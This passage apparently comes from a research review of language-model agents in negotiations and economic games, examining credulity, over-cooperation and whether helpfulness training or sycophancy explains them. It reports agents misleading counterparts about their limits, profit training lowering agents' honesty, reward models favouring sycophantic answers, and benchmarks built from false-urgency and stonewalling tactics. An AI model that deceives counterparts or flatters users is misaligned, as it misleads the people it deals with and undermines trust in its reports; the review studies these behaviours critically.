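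| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 or 0.227 | −0.001 or 0.026 |
| Qwen3-30B, payoff-trained | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |

(The paper reports GPT-5.4's results against the insulting and unyielding sellers twice, with different figures.)

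The seller's begging made little difference to the reward of GPT-5.4, which fell by 0.02, or of the untrained Qwen3-30B, which fell by 0.03. Chance alone could produce changes of that size. Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' modest results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4 did almost as badly against a seller who didn't beg. A sympathetic buyer should also close more deals, at higher prices, but 15 of the study's 16 buyers closed fewer deals with the begging seller than with the neutral one.

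The payoff-trained buyer lost more from the begging than GPT-5.4 did. Its reward fell by 0.07, and the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 92 to 77 per cent. A seller instructed to ask for more at every turn is less likely to accept the very low offers that such a buyer makes.

The buyers exceeded their budgets far more often when the seller was stubborn or abusive than when it pleaded. The untrained Qwen3-30B proposed more than its budget in 8 per cent of negotiations with the begging seller, 10 per cent with the neutral one, 19 per cent with the insulting one and 37 per cent with the unyielding one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 10, 16, 37 and 52 per cent, in the same order. Each proposal above the budget loses the buyer 1 point, which accounts for nearly all of Qwen3-30B's score of −0.369 against the unyielding seller.

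GPT-5.4's reward of about zero against the same seller is less worrying, because leaving without a deal earns 0. It closed a deal in about 7 per cent of those negotiations and never exceeded its budget. It failed to bargain a stubborn seller down, but the seller gained nothing from it.

Emotional pressure may work better when someone has optimised it. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the patterns of emotion that would save a buyer the most money. The algorithm tested a set of patterns in simulated negotiations, kept the most successful, then recombined and altered them for the next trial. Before each message, the buyer received an instruction to feel a particular emotion, such as anger. The sellers were ordinary GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek models. Long and colleagues report that buyers with evolved patterns saved more than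 buyers with no assigned emotion or a single fixed one. But a buyer instructed to feel angry may also make lower offers, and the sellers may have been responding to those rather than to the emotion.

### What payoff training taught the buyer

The payoff-trained buyer learned from about 31,000 negotiations over 60 training steps. A fixed copy of the untrained Qwen3-30B played the seller, and software blocked any reply in which the seller would have sold below cost. The buyer therefore couldn't raise its reward by tricking the seller into selling at a loss.

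In the first dozen training steps, the buyer learned to make very low opening offers. Sellers then refused so often that deals became scarce, and the buyer raised its opening offers a little. In the second half of training it lowered them again, but about 90 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to increasingly sophisticated persuasion.

The buyer in the cologne transcript shows little sophistication. Its opening bluff, which offers $10 and mentions a tight budget, is almost the same as a sample line in its instructions. Its success owed at least as much to the seller, an ordinary assistant model that dropped from a list price of $70 to a supposed minimum of $30 after a single low offer.

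Such a soft seller probably inflated the trained buyer's reward. When GPT-5.4 played the seller instead, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.408, about half of what it earned against the Qwen3-30B seller. GPT-5.4 earned less as a buyer (0.182), and the untrained Qwen3-30B earned far less (−0.274). Part of what the trained buyer had learned therefore carried over to a stronger seller it had not trained against.

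The buyer appears to have learned general bargaining skill in training, and this carried over to the begging seller. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was slightly smaller with the begging seller (0.32) than with the neutral one (0.36). The lead should have been larger with the begging seller if training had made the buyer especially resistant to pleading.

### How far buyers and sellers believe each other

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured credulity more directly. In each round of their game, the buyer and the seller each send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they haven't agreed after six rounds, both get nothing. Each side has a walk-away price, which is the most the buyer should pay or the least the seller should accept. The buyer's is always higher, so a deal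 that suits both is possible.

Each of five models, including GPT-5.2, bargained with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's walk-away price. GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and rated the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. A credulity score of 2 means that an agent weighs the other side's claims critically, and a score of 3 means that it tends to trust them without pushing back.

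Agents that knew both sides' walk-away prices were not honest about their own. Their average honesty scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means statements that are misleading but technically true. In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a walk-away price of $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". The table shows the share the uninformed side got when only its counterpart knew both prices, where 50 per cent is an equal split.

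| Model | Uninformed buyer's share (%) | Uninformed seller's share (%) | Buyer's credulity | Seller's credulity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 68 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 64 | 2.28 | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 62 | 2.25 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 67 | 2.31 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 | 64 | 2.48 | 2.69 |

The uninformed agents were mildly credulous, but only when the other side knew more than they did. When neither side knew the other's price, the scores fell to between 1.4 and 2.1.

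Trusting the other side did not cost the uninformed agents money. All of them got more than half of the available gain, and Sonnet 4.6's buyers, the most credulous of the buyers, got the largest share. Game theory predicts the opposite, because a seller who knows the most a buyer can pay is able to hold out for nearly all of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the informed side's misleading claims did little to move the price, while the informed side itself gave ground towards its counterpart's opening figure. (One sentence in the paper states that the uninformed side comes off worse, which contradicts the shares it reports.)

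The losing agents therefore knew the truth and conceded anyway. It seems more likely that they didn't know how to use their advantage than that they acted out of goodwill, since they were also misleading their counterparts.

Because each model bargained with a copy of itself, these results do not show how it would fare against a more capable opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues partly address this by training Qwen3-8B to increase its own profit, as either buyer or seller, against a fixed untrained copy. With one of their two training methods, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's walk-away price, so on average the buyer would have done better to refuse the deal.

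Training for profit also lowered the agents' honesty scores, by about 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, but did not make the agents more suspicious. When neither side knew the other's price, buyers were slightly more credulous after training, by 0.11 points. This increase appeared in about ten training runs.

Deceptive language did not always cause the damage. In an example from a version that learned both roles together, the trained agent's messages are as bland as the untrained model's, but its offers go past the point at which its counterpart should walk away. An agent that accepts such an offer has failed to compare the price with its own limit.

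### Urgency, authority and hard bargaining

Scripted counterparts make it easier to isolate the effect of a single tactic. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Dylan Liu (2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test in which agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person. The counterpart follows fixed rules, and each situation has one cooperative version and several manipulative ones. An agent succeeds if it reaches a deal within the person's limits, or walks away when no such deal exists, without overstepping its authority or revealing confidential information. With the cooperative counterpart, 17 open-weight models succeeded 38 per cent of the time on average. Four of the manipulative tactics changed this rate as follows.

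| Tactic | What the counterpart does | Change in success (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowballing | Opens with an extreme offer and concedes slowly | −7 |
| Stonewalling | Claims that its offer is final when it isn't | −9 |
| False urgency | Claims that an offer is about to expire, although its offers will improve | 0 |
| False authority | Invents a legal or policy limit on what it can offer | +1 (not significant) |

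When the counterpart uses false urgency or false authority, it changes only what it says and makes offers by the same rules as in the cooperative version. The models' average success hardly changed under these two tactics, although an agent that believed the false claims should have done worse. Lowballing and stonewalling make the offers themselves less generous, and both reduced success.

A company that stonewalls also falsely claims that the agent has nobody higher up to appeal to, so stonewalling tests whether models believe false claims as well as how they bargain. The models appealed anyway in 56 per cent of these negotiations. In the rest, they may have believed the company or never considered appealing.

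The results for urgency and authority are weaker evidence against credulity than they seem, because an agent that believed a false deadline and rushed into a poor price would still count as successful if the price was within the person's limits. Dylan Liu also limited how much the models could reason before answering, and did not test models available only through their developers' own services.

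### Knowing what the other side wants

When a negotiation covers several terms, a skilled agent can give way on those that matter little to it and ask for something in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play both the buyer and the seller of a car. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, car model and warranty, and each had its own private priorities among them. In some trials, the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities.

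Cosentino and colleagues scored each result from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for the agent's ideal deal. When neither agent had a list of priorities, sellers averaged 0.446 and buyers 0.650. When only the seller had a list, which gave the buyer's priorities, the seller's average fell to 0.402 and the buyer's rose to 0.719. The seller's fall could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is too large for that.

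In their written reasoning, informed agents often identified the other side's main priorities early and correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Sellers then moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, but got little or nothing on their own priorities in exchange. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preference in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers did not make up for this in the price. The average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

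Qwen3-235B plainly made concessions as a seller, but general goodwill doesn't easily explain them, because as a buyer it tended to move against what it believed the seller wanted. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, would presumably have made the model more accommodating in both roles. It may instead have been imitating how sellers treat customers in its training text, though the study doesn't test this.

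Other results suggest that the agents bargain poorly. The final price followed the first price either side named far more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both sides had lists, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and did not make the deals more efficient. The agents could propose a sensible trade in a single turn, but they did not coordinate these trades over the whole negotiation.

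### Claude as a trader

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had agents trade its employees' real belongings. In December 2025, it gave 69 employees $100 each to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without human intervention. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

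Anthropic ran four versions of this market. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

People whose agent was Haiku got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Haiku sold one broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

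In the $65 sale, the buying agent's owner had asked it to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, so it pleaded poverty and described wiping a tear from its eye. The Opus seller had asked for $75 and the buyer offered $55. They settled halfway, so the pleading may have gained no more than ordinary haggling would have.

Anthropic attributes the price gap between Opus and Haiku to model quality. Both are assistants from the same company, so a difference in bargaining skill is the simpler explanation, although Haiku could also be more accommodating.

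Telling agents to bargain aggressively did not significantly change their chance of selling, the prices they got or the prices they paid. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. If politeness were costing the agents money, instructions to be aggressive should have helped them.

Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial, and the participants were colleagues, so these losses came from ordinary haggling rather than attempts to cheat. The owners barely noticed them, rating Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

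## How helpfulness training could cause over-cooperation

Researchers who find a language model too generous often attribute this to the training that made it an assistant. That training may have taught the model to agree with whoever is speaking, to treat its counterpart as a user it should help, or to avoid retaliating because retaliation resembles harm. It may also have never exposed the model to a counterpart that exploited its cooperation. Other explanations don't involve assistant training. The model may be imitating cooperative people in its training text, or it may not understand the game.

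### Generosity that researchers link to training

GPT-3.5 looked unusually kind in an early study. In June 2023, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had it play a one-round prisoner's dilemma for *Playing games with GPT*. It cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people in laboratory experiments. It also gave away more than people do in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money. According to a review, *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), it never kept all the money, whereas some people do.

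Brookins and DeBacker describe these choices as evidence of preferences "embedded" in the model, and they don't name any stage of training as the cause in their abstract. Comparing one finished assistant with a group of people couldn't identify the cause anyway. A single round also doesn't show how GPT-3.5 would treat a partner who had already defected.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, but Llama 3.2 3B offered 68 per cent on average and Mistral 7B offered 62 per cent. Araujo and Uhlig consider RLHF the likely reason for these high offers and suggest that it may "over-correct for politeness".

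The study attributes Llama's and Mistral's generosity to assistant training, but it can't show whether the training caused it because the sample contains no base models. GPT-5 mini, which is also an assistant, offered only 7.5 per cent, so assistant training doesn't reliably make models generous.

### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

According to the best-studied explanation, if the people who rate answers prefer ones that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and preference training then makes the assistant more sycophantic. In a negotiation, the assistant might accept a seller's claim about costs just as it accepts a user's mistaken opinion.

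Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer answers that agree with them. They used an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those labels. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

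Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

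The effect on the assistant's behaviour was less consistent. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so they conclude that earlier stages of training probably contributed.

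Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three preference datasets on how far they agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. One was HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had sampled. The last two columns show how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

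| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Preferred answer less agreeable (%) | Difference, all claims (points) | Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement only slightly overall, and in many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement, while raters for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, leaned slightly against it. Preference data can therefore reward sycophancy, but how much depends on who rates the answers and what they rate.

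Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which is better evidence of cause than an analysis of existing data. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to score well with an automated judge, whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasis agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained without it. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had chosen values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. They also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

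These experiments measure agreement in conversation, which is different from cooperation with a rival. The two are similar when a seller lies about its costs, because the buyer also has to decide whether to accept a false statement. But in a game without messages, a rival that defects states no opinion for the model to agree with, so sycophancy should matter much less.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest that sycophancy may explain poor bargaining. They had two copies of a small Llama model divide 100 units each of two goods. In their main example, one agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the reverse preference. Each agent would get 200 points if it took all of its preferred good, but only 150 if they split both goods evenly. When the agents negotiated freely and reached a deal, they obtained about 75 per cent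 of the best possible total, roughly what an even split would have earned.

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that RLHF may make assistants agreeable and therefore quick to concede, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't test this. An even split doesn't look much like a concession, because both agents get less than they could have and neither gains from the other giving way. The agents may instead have failed to discover that they had different preferences for the goods.

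### GPT-4.1 under public scrutiny

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interpret extra cooperation by GPT-4.1 as sycophancy. They had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 play a public goods game in groups of ten. Each player started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its wealth to put into a pot in each of ten rounds. The researchers tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each token a player put in returned 0.3 tokens to that player and 2.7 to the other nine combined.

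Some groups included one or two scripted players who always contributed their full amount. In the public version, players saw what each of the others had contributed, while in the anonymous version they saw only the average. Hu and colleagues also varied whether the players knew when the game would end. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 108 games. Before each decision, the model predicted the other players' average contribution, so the researchers could see whether it gave more or less than it expected from them.

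When the group included scripted players, models generally gave less relative to what they predicted the others would give. But in public groups with two scripted players, GPT-4.1 gave more than it expected from the others. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, the combination of publicity and two scripted players raised GPT-4.1's contributions relative to its predictions by about 4 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects.

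Hu and colleagues argue that RLHF trains models to seek approval, and that GPT-4.1 therefore feigned generosity while others were watching. They did not compare versions of GPT-4.1 with different training, so this explanation too is untested. When giving was public, GPT-4.1 could also see that two particular players always gave everything, and the others could see what GPT-4.1 gave. A player interested only in its own tokens might give more in public to encourage the others to do the same.

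Some of GPT-4.1's extra cooperation outlasted the scrutiny in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which contradicts their claim that the model immediately returned to self-interest and so confirmed their explanation. After the tenth round, each model played a single round with nine strangers and no record of past contributions. GPT-4.1 generally gave very little in this round, but it gave more if it had come from a public group with two scripted players.

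### Mistaking the counterpart for the user

A chat model receives text in marked turns. The developer's instructions usually come first, and then the user and the assistant alternate. This format has no separate role for a rival. In Albayaydh and Zhao's sample code, the instructions contain the agent's goals, and every message from the other agent arrives as a user turn. Assistant training rewarded the model for satisfying whoever wrote the user turns. In a negotiation, the same habit could lead it to serve the seller instead of the buyer it represents.

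Having the real buyer write the user turns and quote the seller's messages in them would help distinguish this mistake from sycophancy. A model that had mistaken the seller for its user should then bargain harder, while one that agrees with any speaker should still give in to the seller.

Araujo and Uhlig found that a model can play very differently when it is serving a person. In some of their prompts, the model divided money between itself and an opponent. In others, a person asked for help with the same decision. They estimated by regression that Llama 3.3 70B would offer an AI opponent all of a $10 sum when playing for itself, but only about $1 when advising a person. An assistant that gives away its own money because it has no use for it could well still be careful with its user's.

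The other models don't show a consistent pattern. Against an AI opponent, three of the six offered less when advising a person, and three offered more. The opponent in this game sends no messages, so the study doesn't test whether a model confuses its opponent with its user.

### Treating retaliation as harm

Harmlessness training rewards a model for refusing to threaten, deceive or injure people. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, defecting in response to a defection cuts the partner's score for that round from 5 points to 1. Hard bargaining often involves bluffs and threats to walk away. A model that treats such moves as harmful might keep cooperating, or concede, even without being trained to be agreeable.

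Developers sometimes get the training signals for helpfulness and harmlessness from different sources, which would make the two signals' effects easier to separate. Sharma and colleagues report that the reward model for Claude 2 was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

The behaviour of finished assistants gives this explanation little support. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 defected after about 95 per cent of its partner's defections, and in tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, informed agents regularly misled their counterparts. But a model may not recognise a move as harmful when the moves are labelled A and B. Researchers could test this by calling one move "punish" or "betray" and checking whether the name deters a model more after harmlessness training than before it.

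### No adversary in training

Assistant training usually includes no opponent who could exploit an overly generous answer, so the model never loses reward for being too trusting. Most evaluations don't reveal the problem either because, as *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* points out, they test one model with one user and one response. An assistant could do well on them and still lose money to a hostile negotiator.

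The lack of an adversary during training can explain why a model's excessive kindness persists, but not where it came from. It also doesn't make exploitation inevitable, since the models in Affonso's study retaliated against defectors even though most of them probably had little or no training against opponents. They may have learned to retaliate from the many texts about the prisoner's dilemma, and fewer texts may show how to resist a plausible lie. The most direct test would be to train models against opponents who profit from their mistakes and see whether the mistakes become rarer.

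### Human norms and misunderstanding

A base model learns from text in which people cooperate, recommend cooperation and condemn cheats, so it could be cooperative even before helpfulness training. Imitating how people act in experiments wouldn't explain why GPT-3.5 cooperated so much more often than they do, but imitating what people write might, since people may praise cooperation more than they practise it. Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, that GPT cooperated more than people. They examined its choices as goal-oriented behaviour, which leaves open whether it was pursuing something other than its own payoff.

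A model may also cooperate by mistake, because it misreads the payoffs or loses track of earlier rounds. If so, better reasoning should reduce cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms of cooperation. These results are consistent with models cooperating by mistake, but the models may have differed in more than their ability to reason.

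### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Four comparisons would help tell these explanations apart. In the table, "tuned" means a model that has had assistant training, and "give way" means either cooperating with a defector or conceding to a negotiator.

| Explanation | Base model or tuned model | Helpfulness data alone or harmlessness data alone | Counterpart inside or outside the user turn | Moves alone or moves with talk |
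| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with the speaker | Tuned models give way more | Helpfulness data has the larger effect | Little difference | Models give way mainly when there is talk |
| Mistaking the counterpart for the user | Tuned models give way more | Helpfulness data has the larger effect | Models give way mainly when the counterpart is inside | Talk increases the effect because it can contain requests |
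| Treating retaliation as harm | Tuned models retaliate less | Harmlessness data has the larger effect | Little difference | The effect appears in both if the model recognises the harm |
| No adversary in training | Existing kindness persists after tuning | Little difference | Little difference | The effect appears in both, especially with unfamiliar tricks |
| Norms from human text | Base models already give way | Little difference | Little difference | The effect appears in both |
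| Misunderstanding the game | Base models make at least as many mistakes | Little difference | Little difference | Mistakes increase as the game gets more complicated |

A base model that cooperates with a defector may do so because it isn't following the goal in the prompt. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) tested versions of GPT-3 with and without instruction training in several games. Asking the versions without instruction training to play a role, such as a game theorist, tended to have no significant effect.

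The human-norms and misunderstanding explanations also predict similar behavior in most columns. Checking for errors in both directions would help separate them, because a confused model should sometimes defect against a reliable cooperator, which a model imitating kind people should rarely do. In Affonso's study, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after cooperation than after defection, which looks more like confusion.

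### Training on helpfulness and harmlessness separately

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but they measured attitudes to risk instead of cooperation. They took a version of Mistral 7B that they describe as unaligned and fine-tuned separate copies on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, and another copy on all three. They then asked the models about their attitude to risk and gave them investment decisions to make.

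The model trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty described itself as risk-averse 98 per cent of the time, whereas the original model most often called itself risk-neutral. Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read companies' earnings calls and predict future investment. The average predicted investment score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after harmlessness training and 0.001 after training on all three. Training on helpfulness or honesty alone also lowered the score, so the shift towards caution was not specific to harmlessness training.

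Each principle had only about 60 examples, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for validation. The combined model saw three times as many examples as the others, so its greater caution could come from more training as well as from the mixture of principles. The researchers did not train a copy on unrelated examples, so some of the change may be a general effect of fine-tuning.

If assistant training makes models more cautious, the consequences would depend on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets at least 1 point while a cooperator risks getting 0, so a cautious model might defect more. In a negotiation, it might accept a poor offer to avoid getting no deal. The same training could then make a model harder to exploit in a prisoner's dilemma and easier to exploit in a negotiation, without changing how much weight it gives to its counterpart's interests.

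## Cooperation before and after assistant training

The most direct way to test whether assistant training makes models over-cooperative is to compare base models with the assistants trained from them. If the training has this effect, the assistants should cooperate more, especially with partners that defect. In the main experiment of this kind, the assistants mostly cooperated less. But the base models' choices are hard to interpret, and the experiment didn't include a partner that always defects.

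Experiments on finished assistants can't replace this comparison. Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, proposes a standard format for describing faults in AI models, based on doctors' case reports. It separates a model's "Core", meaning its weights and training, from its "Shell", meaning its instructions and surroundings. Jeong gives "cooperative behavior from RLHF helpfulness training" as an example of a Core tendency. In the main experiment, added instructions overrode a model's default cooperation. This shows that the finished model cooperates by default, but the default could have come from pretraining rather than RLHF. Similarly, finding a small chat model that doesn't cooperate by default wouldn't rule out an effect of RLHF on cooperation, because chat models have been through assistant training too.

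### An early comparison with GPT-3

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) gives the claim some support. It tested GPT-3 models and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, on 786 short stories based on simple games. In the dictator game, for instance, the model chose between a generous, an equal and a stingy split. In another game, it chose how harshly to punish someone who had broken an agreement. Larger GPT-3 models with instruction training tended to choose options that could be considered cooperative. Size made little difference in the other models.

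These stories reveal little about how a model treats a defector, because the model makes a single choice and no partner responds. Only 182 of the stories were prisoner's dilemmas, and a language model wrote 136 of those. Checking them was also difficult, and the researchers report that judges wrongly accepted up to 85 per cent of the faulty prisoner's dilemmas. The stories described the options in ordinary words, such as attacking or sharing, so the larger models may simply have become better at recognising which answer sounds good.

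### Seven families at three stages of training

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues had the base, supervised and later versions of seven model families play seven social dilemmas. The models are small by current standards, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The later versions had been through preference training, except in DeepSeekMath, where the later stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics.

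Copies of one version played each other for 200 rounds. Their prompt included an instruction to maximise their long-run points and a record of either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. In each round, each copy wrote a rationale and then chose a labelled action. The researchers varied the payoffs within each game, giving 84 combinations in total, and ran each one five times.

Their prisoner's dilemma has three players. Each starts a round with 2 points and can donate, which means giving up some points so that both of the others gain some. Suppose a donor gives up 0.6 points and each of the others gains 0.6. If all three donate, each ends the round with 2.6 points, and if none do, each ends with 2. A lone donor ends with 1.4 while the other two get 2.6. Whatever the others do, a player earns 0.6 more in the current round by not donating.

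With 40 rounds visible, the base models donated in about 54 per cent of rounds on average. The supervised versions donated in 13 to 16 per cent, depending on the payoffs, and the later versions in 9 to 12 per cent. The table gives these averages by model family, along with results for a public goods game in which each player contributes everything or nothing. All figures are percentages of rounds, averaged over the payoffs.

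| Family | Donation: base | Donation: supervised | Donation: later | Public goods: base | Public goods: supervised | Public goods: later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 96 | 9 | 4 | 99 | 36 | 4 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 89 | 14 | 6 | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Zephyr-7B | 48 | 27 | 15 | 48 | 54 | 89 |
| InternLM2-7B | 42 | 31 | 35 | 37 | 39 | 46 |
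| OLMo-3-7B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 53 | 41 |
| Average | 54 | 14 | 10 | 58 | 38 | 37 |

In the donation game, cooperation fell sharply after training in four families and somewhat in InternLM2. The OLMo and Nemotron base models hardly ever donated, so training could barely reduce their cooperation. Training did not turn any defecting model into a cooperating one. The pattern was similar across the six games in which each player has two options. Averaged over families, the supervised versions cooperated less than the base models at 66 of 68 payoff settings, and the later versions did so at 64.

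### What the base models' 54 per cent means

The base models varied so widely in the donation game that their average doesn't describe a typical model. Three donated almost every time, two almost never, and two in a little under half of rounds. Choosing at random would produce a rate near half, and a fixed preference for one answer could produce a rate near 0 or 100%.

The payoffs barely affected the average, which stayed between 52.9 and 54.3 per cent whether a donation gave the other players 2.4 times what the donor gave up or only 1.1 times. A player weighing its own loss against the group's gain should donate more at the higher multiple.

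The results for the base model of SmolLM2 are the most suspect. It cooperated in more than 99 per cent of rounds in each of the five games where players have the same two options. But in the traveller's dilemma, where cooperating means naming a high price, its average price was about 4 on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest). A model that always picked the first option would produce the same pattern if the prompts listed the cooperative action first and the prices in ascending order.

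Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for Tülu, donated in 89 per cent of rounds. This might be a real inclination to cooperate, since *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a stronger internal lean towards cooperation in the base version of the earlier Llama-3-8B than in its assistant version.

Other base models' behaviour varied with the game. OLMo's base model volunteered to provide a shared benefit in 83 per cent of rounds when volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, but in only 30 per cent when it cost seven-eighths. It nearly always joined a project that paid each participant if enough players joined, but donated in only 2 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Nemotron's base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, showed a similar contrast between the same two games.

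The base models that most clearly distinguished between games were therefore already uncooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the fall in average cooperation comes from base models that cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. This weakens the case that assistant training makes models more selfish. The training may instead teach them to follow the prompt, which in this experiment told them to maximise their points.

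The tuned versions responded somewhat more to incentives than the base models did. In the public goods game, contributions fell by about 10 points from the most to the least favourable payoffs in both the supervised and the later versions, compared with 3 points in the base models. In the donation game, even the tuned versions changed by only about 2 points.

Base models also struggle to answer in the required form. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, gave models an unfinished line of code to complete with a decision, and the base models assigned about 90 per cent of their probability to valid answers. With a looser ending, the share fell below 10 per cent. The models in *Coopshift* had to write a rationale before choosing, which gives a base model more room to drift from the task.

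### Games in which training raised cooperation

The public goods results support the claim more than their average suggests. Average contributions fell from 58 per cent in the base models to 37 per cent in the later versions, but the entire fall came from SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu, whose base models contributed almost every time. In each of the other four families, the later version contributed more than the base model, and their average rose from about 28 to 47 per cent. Zephyr rose from 48 to 89 per cent, while OLMo's small rise could easily be due to chance.

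Leaving out the three families with the highest base rates makes an increase more likely, since a model that already contributes in 99 per cent of rounds can hardly contribute more often. But we can learn little from their near-constant answers about how training changed their tendency to cooperate. In the models whose base versions had room to change in either direction, training raised contributions to a public good and reduced donations in the prisoner's dilemma.

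Liu and colleagues also tested one-time decisions, with no past rounds and no mention of future ones. In the public goods game, the later versions contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the supervised versions. This result is their clearest evidence that preference training makes models more generous. In the other six games, the differences ranged from −3.9 to +3.5 points and varied widely between model families.

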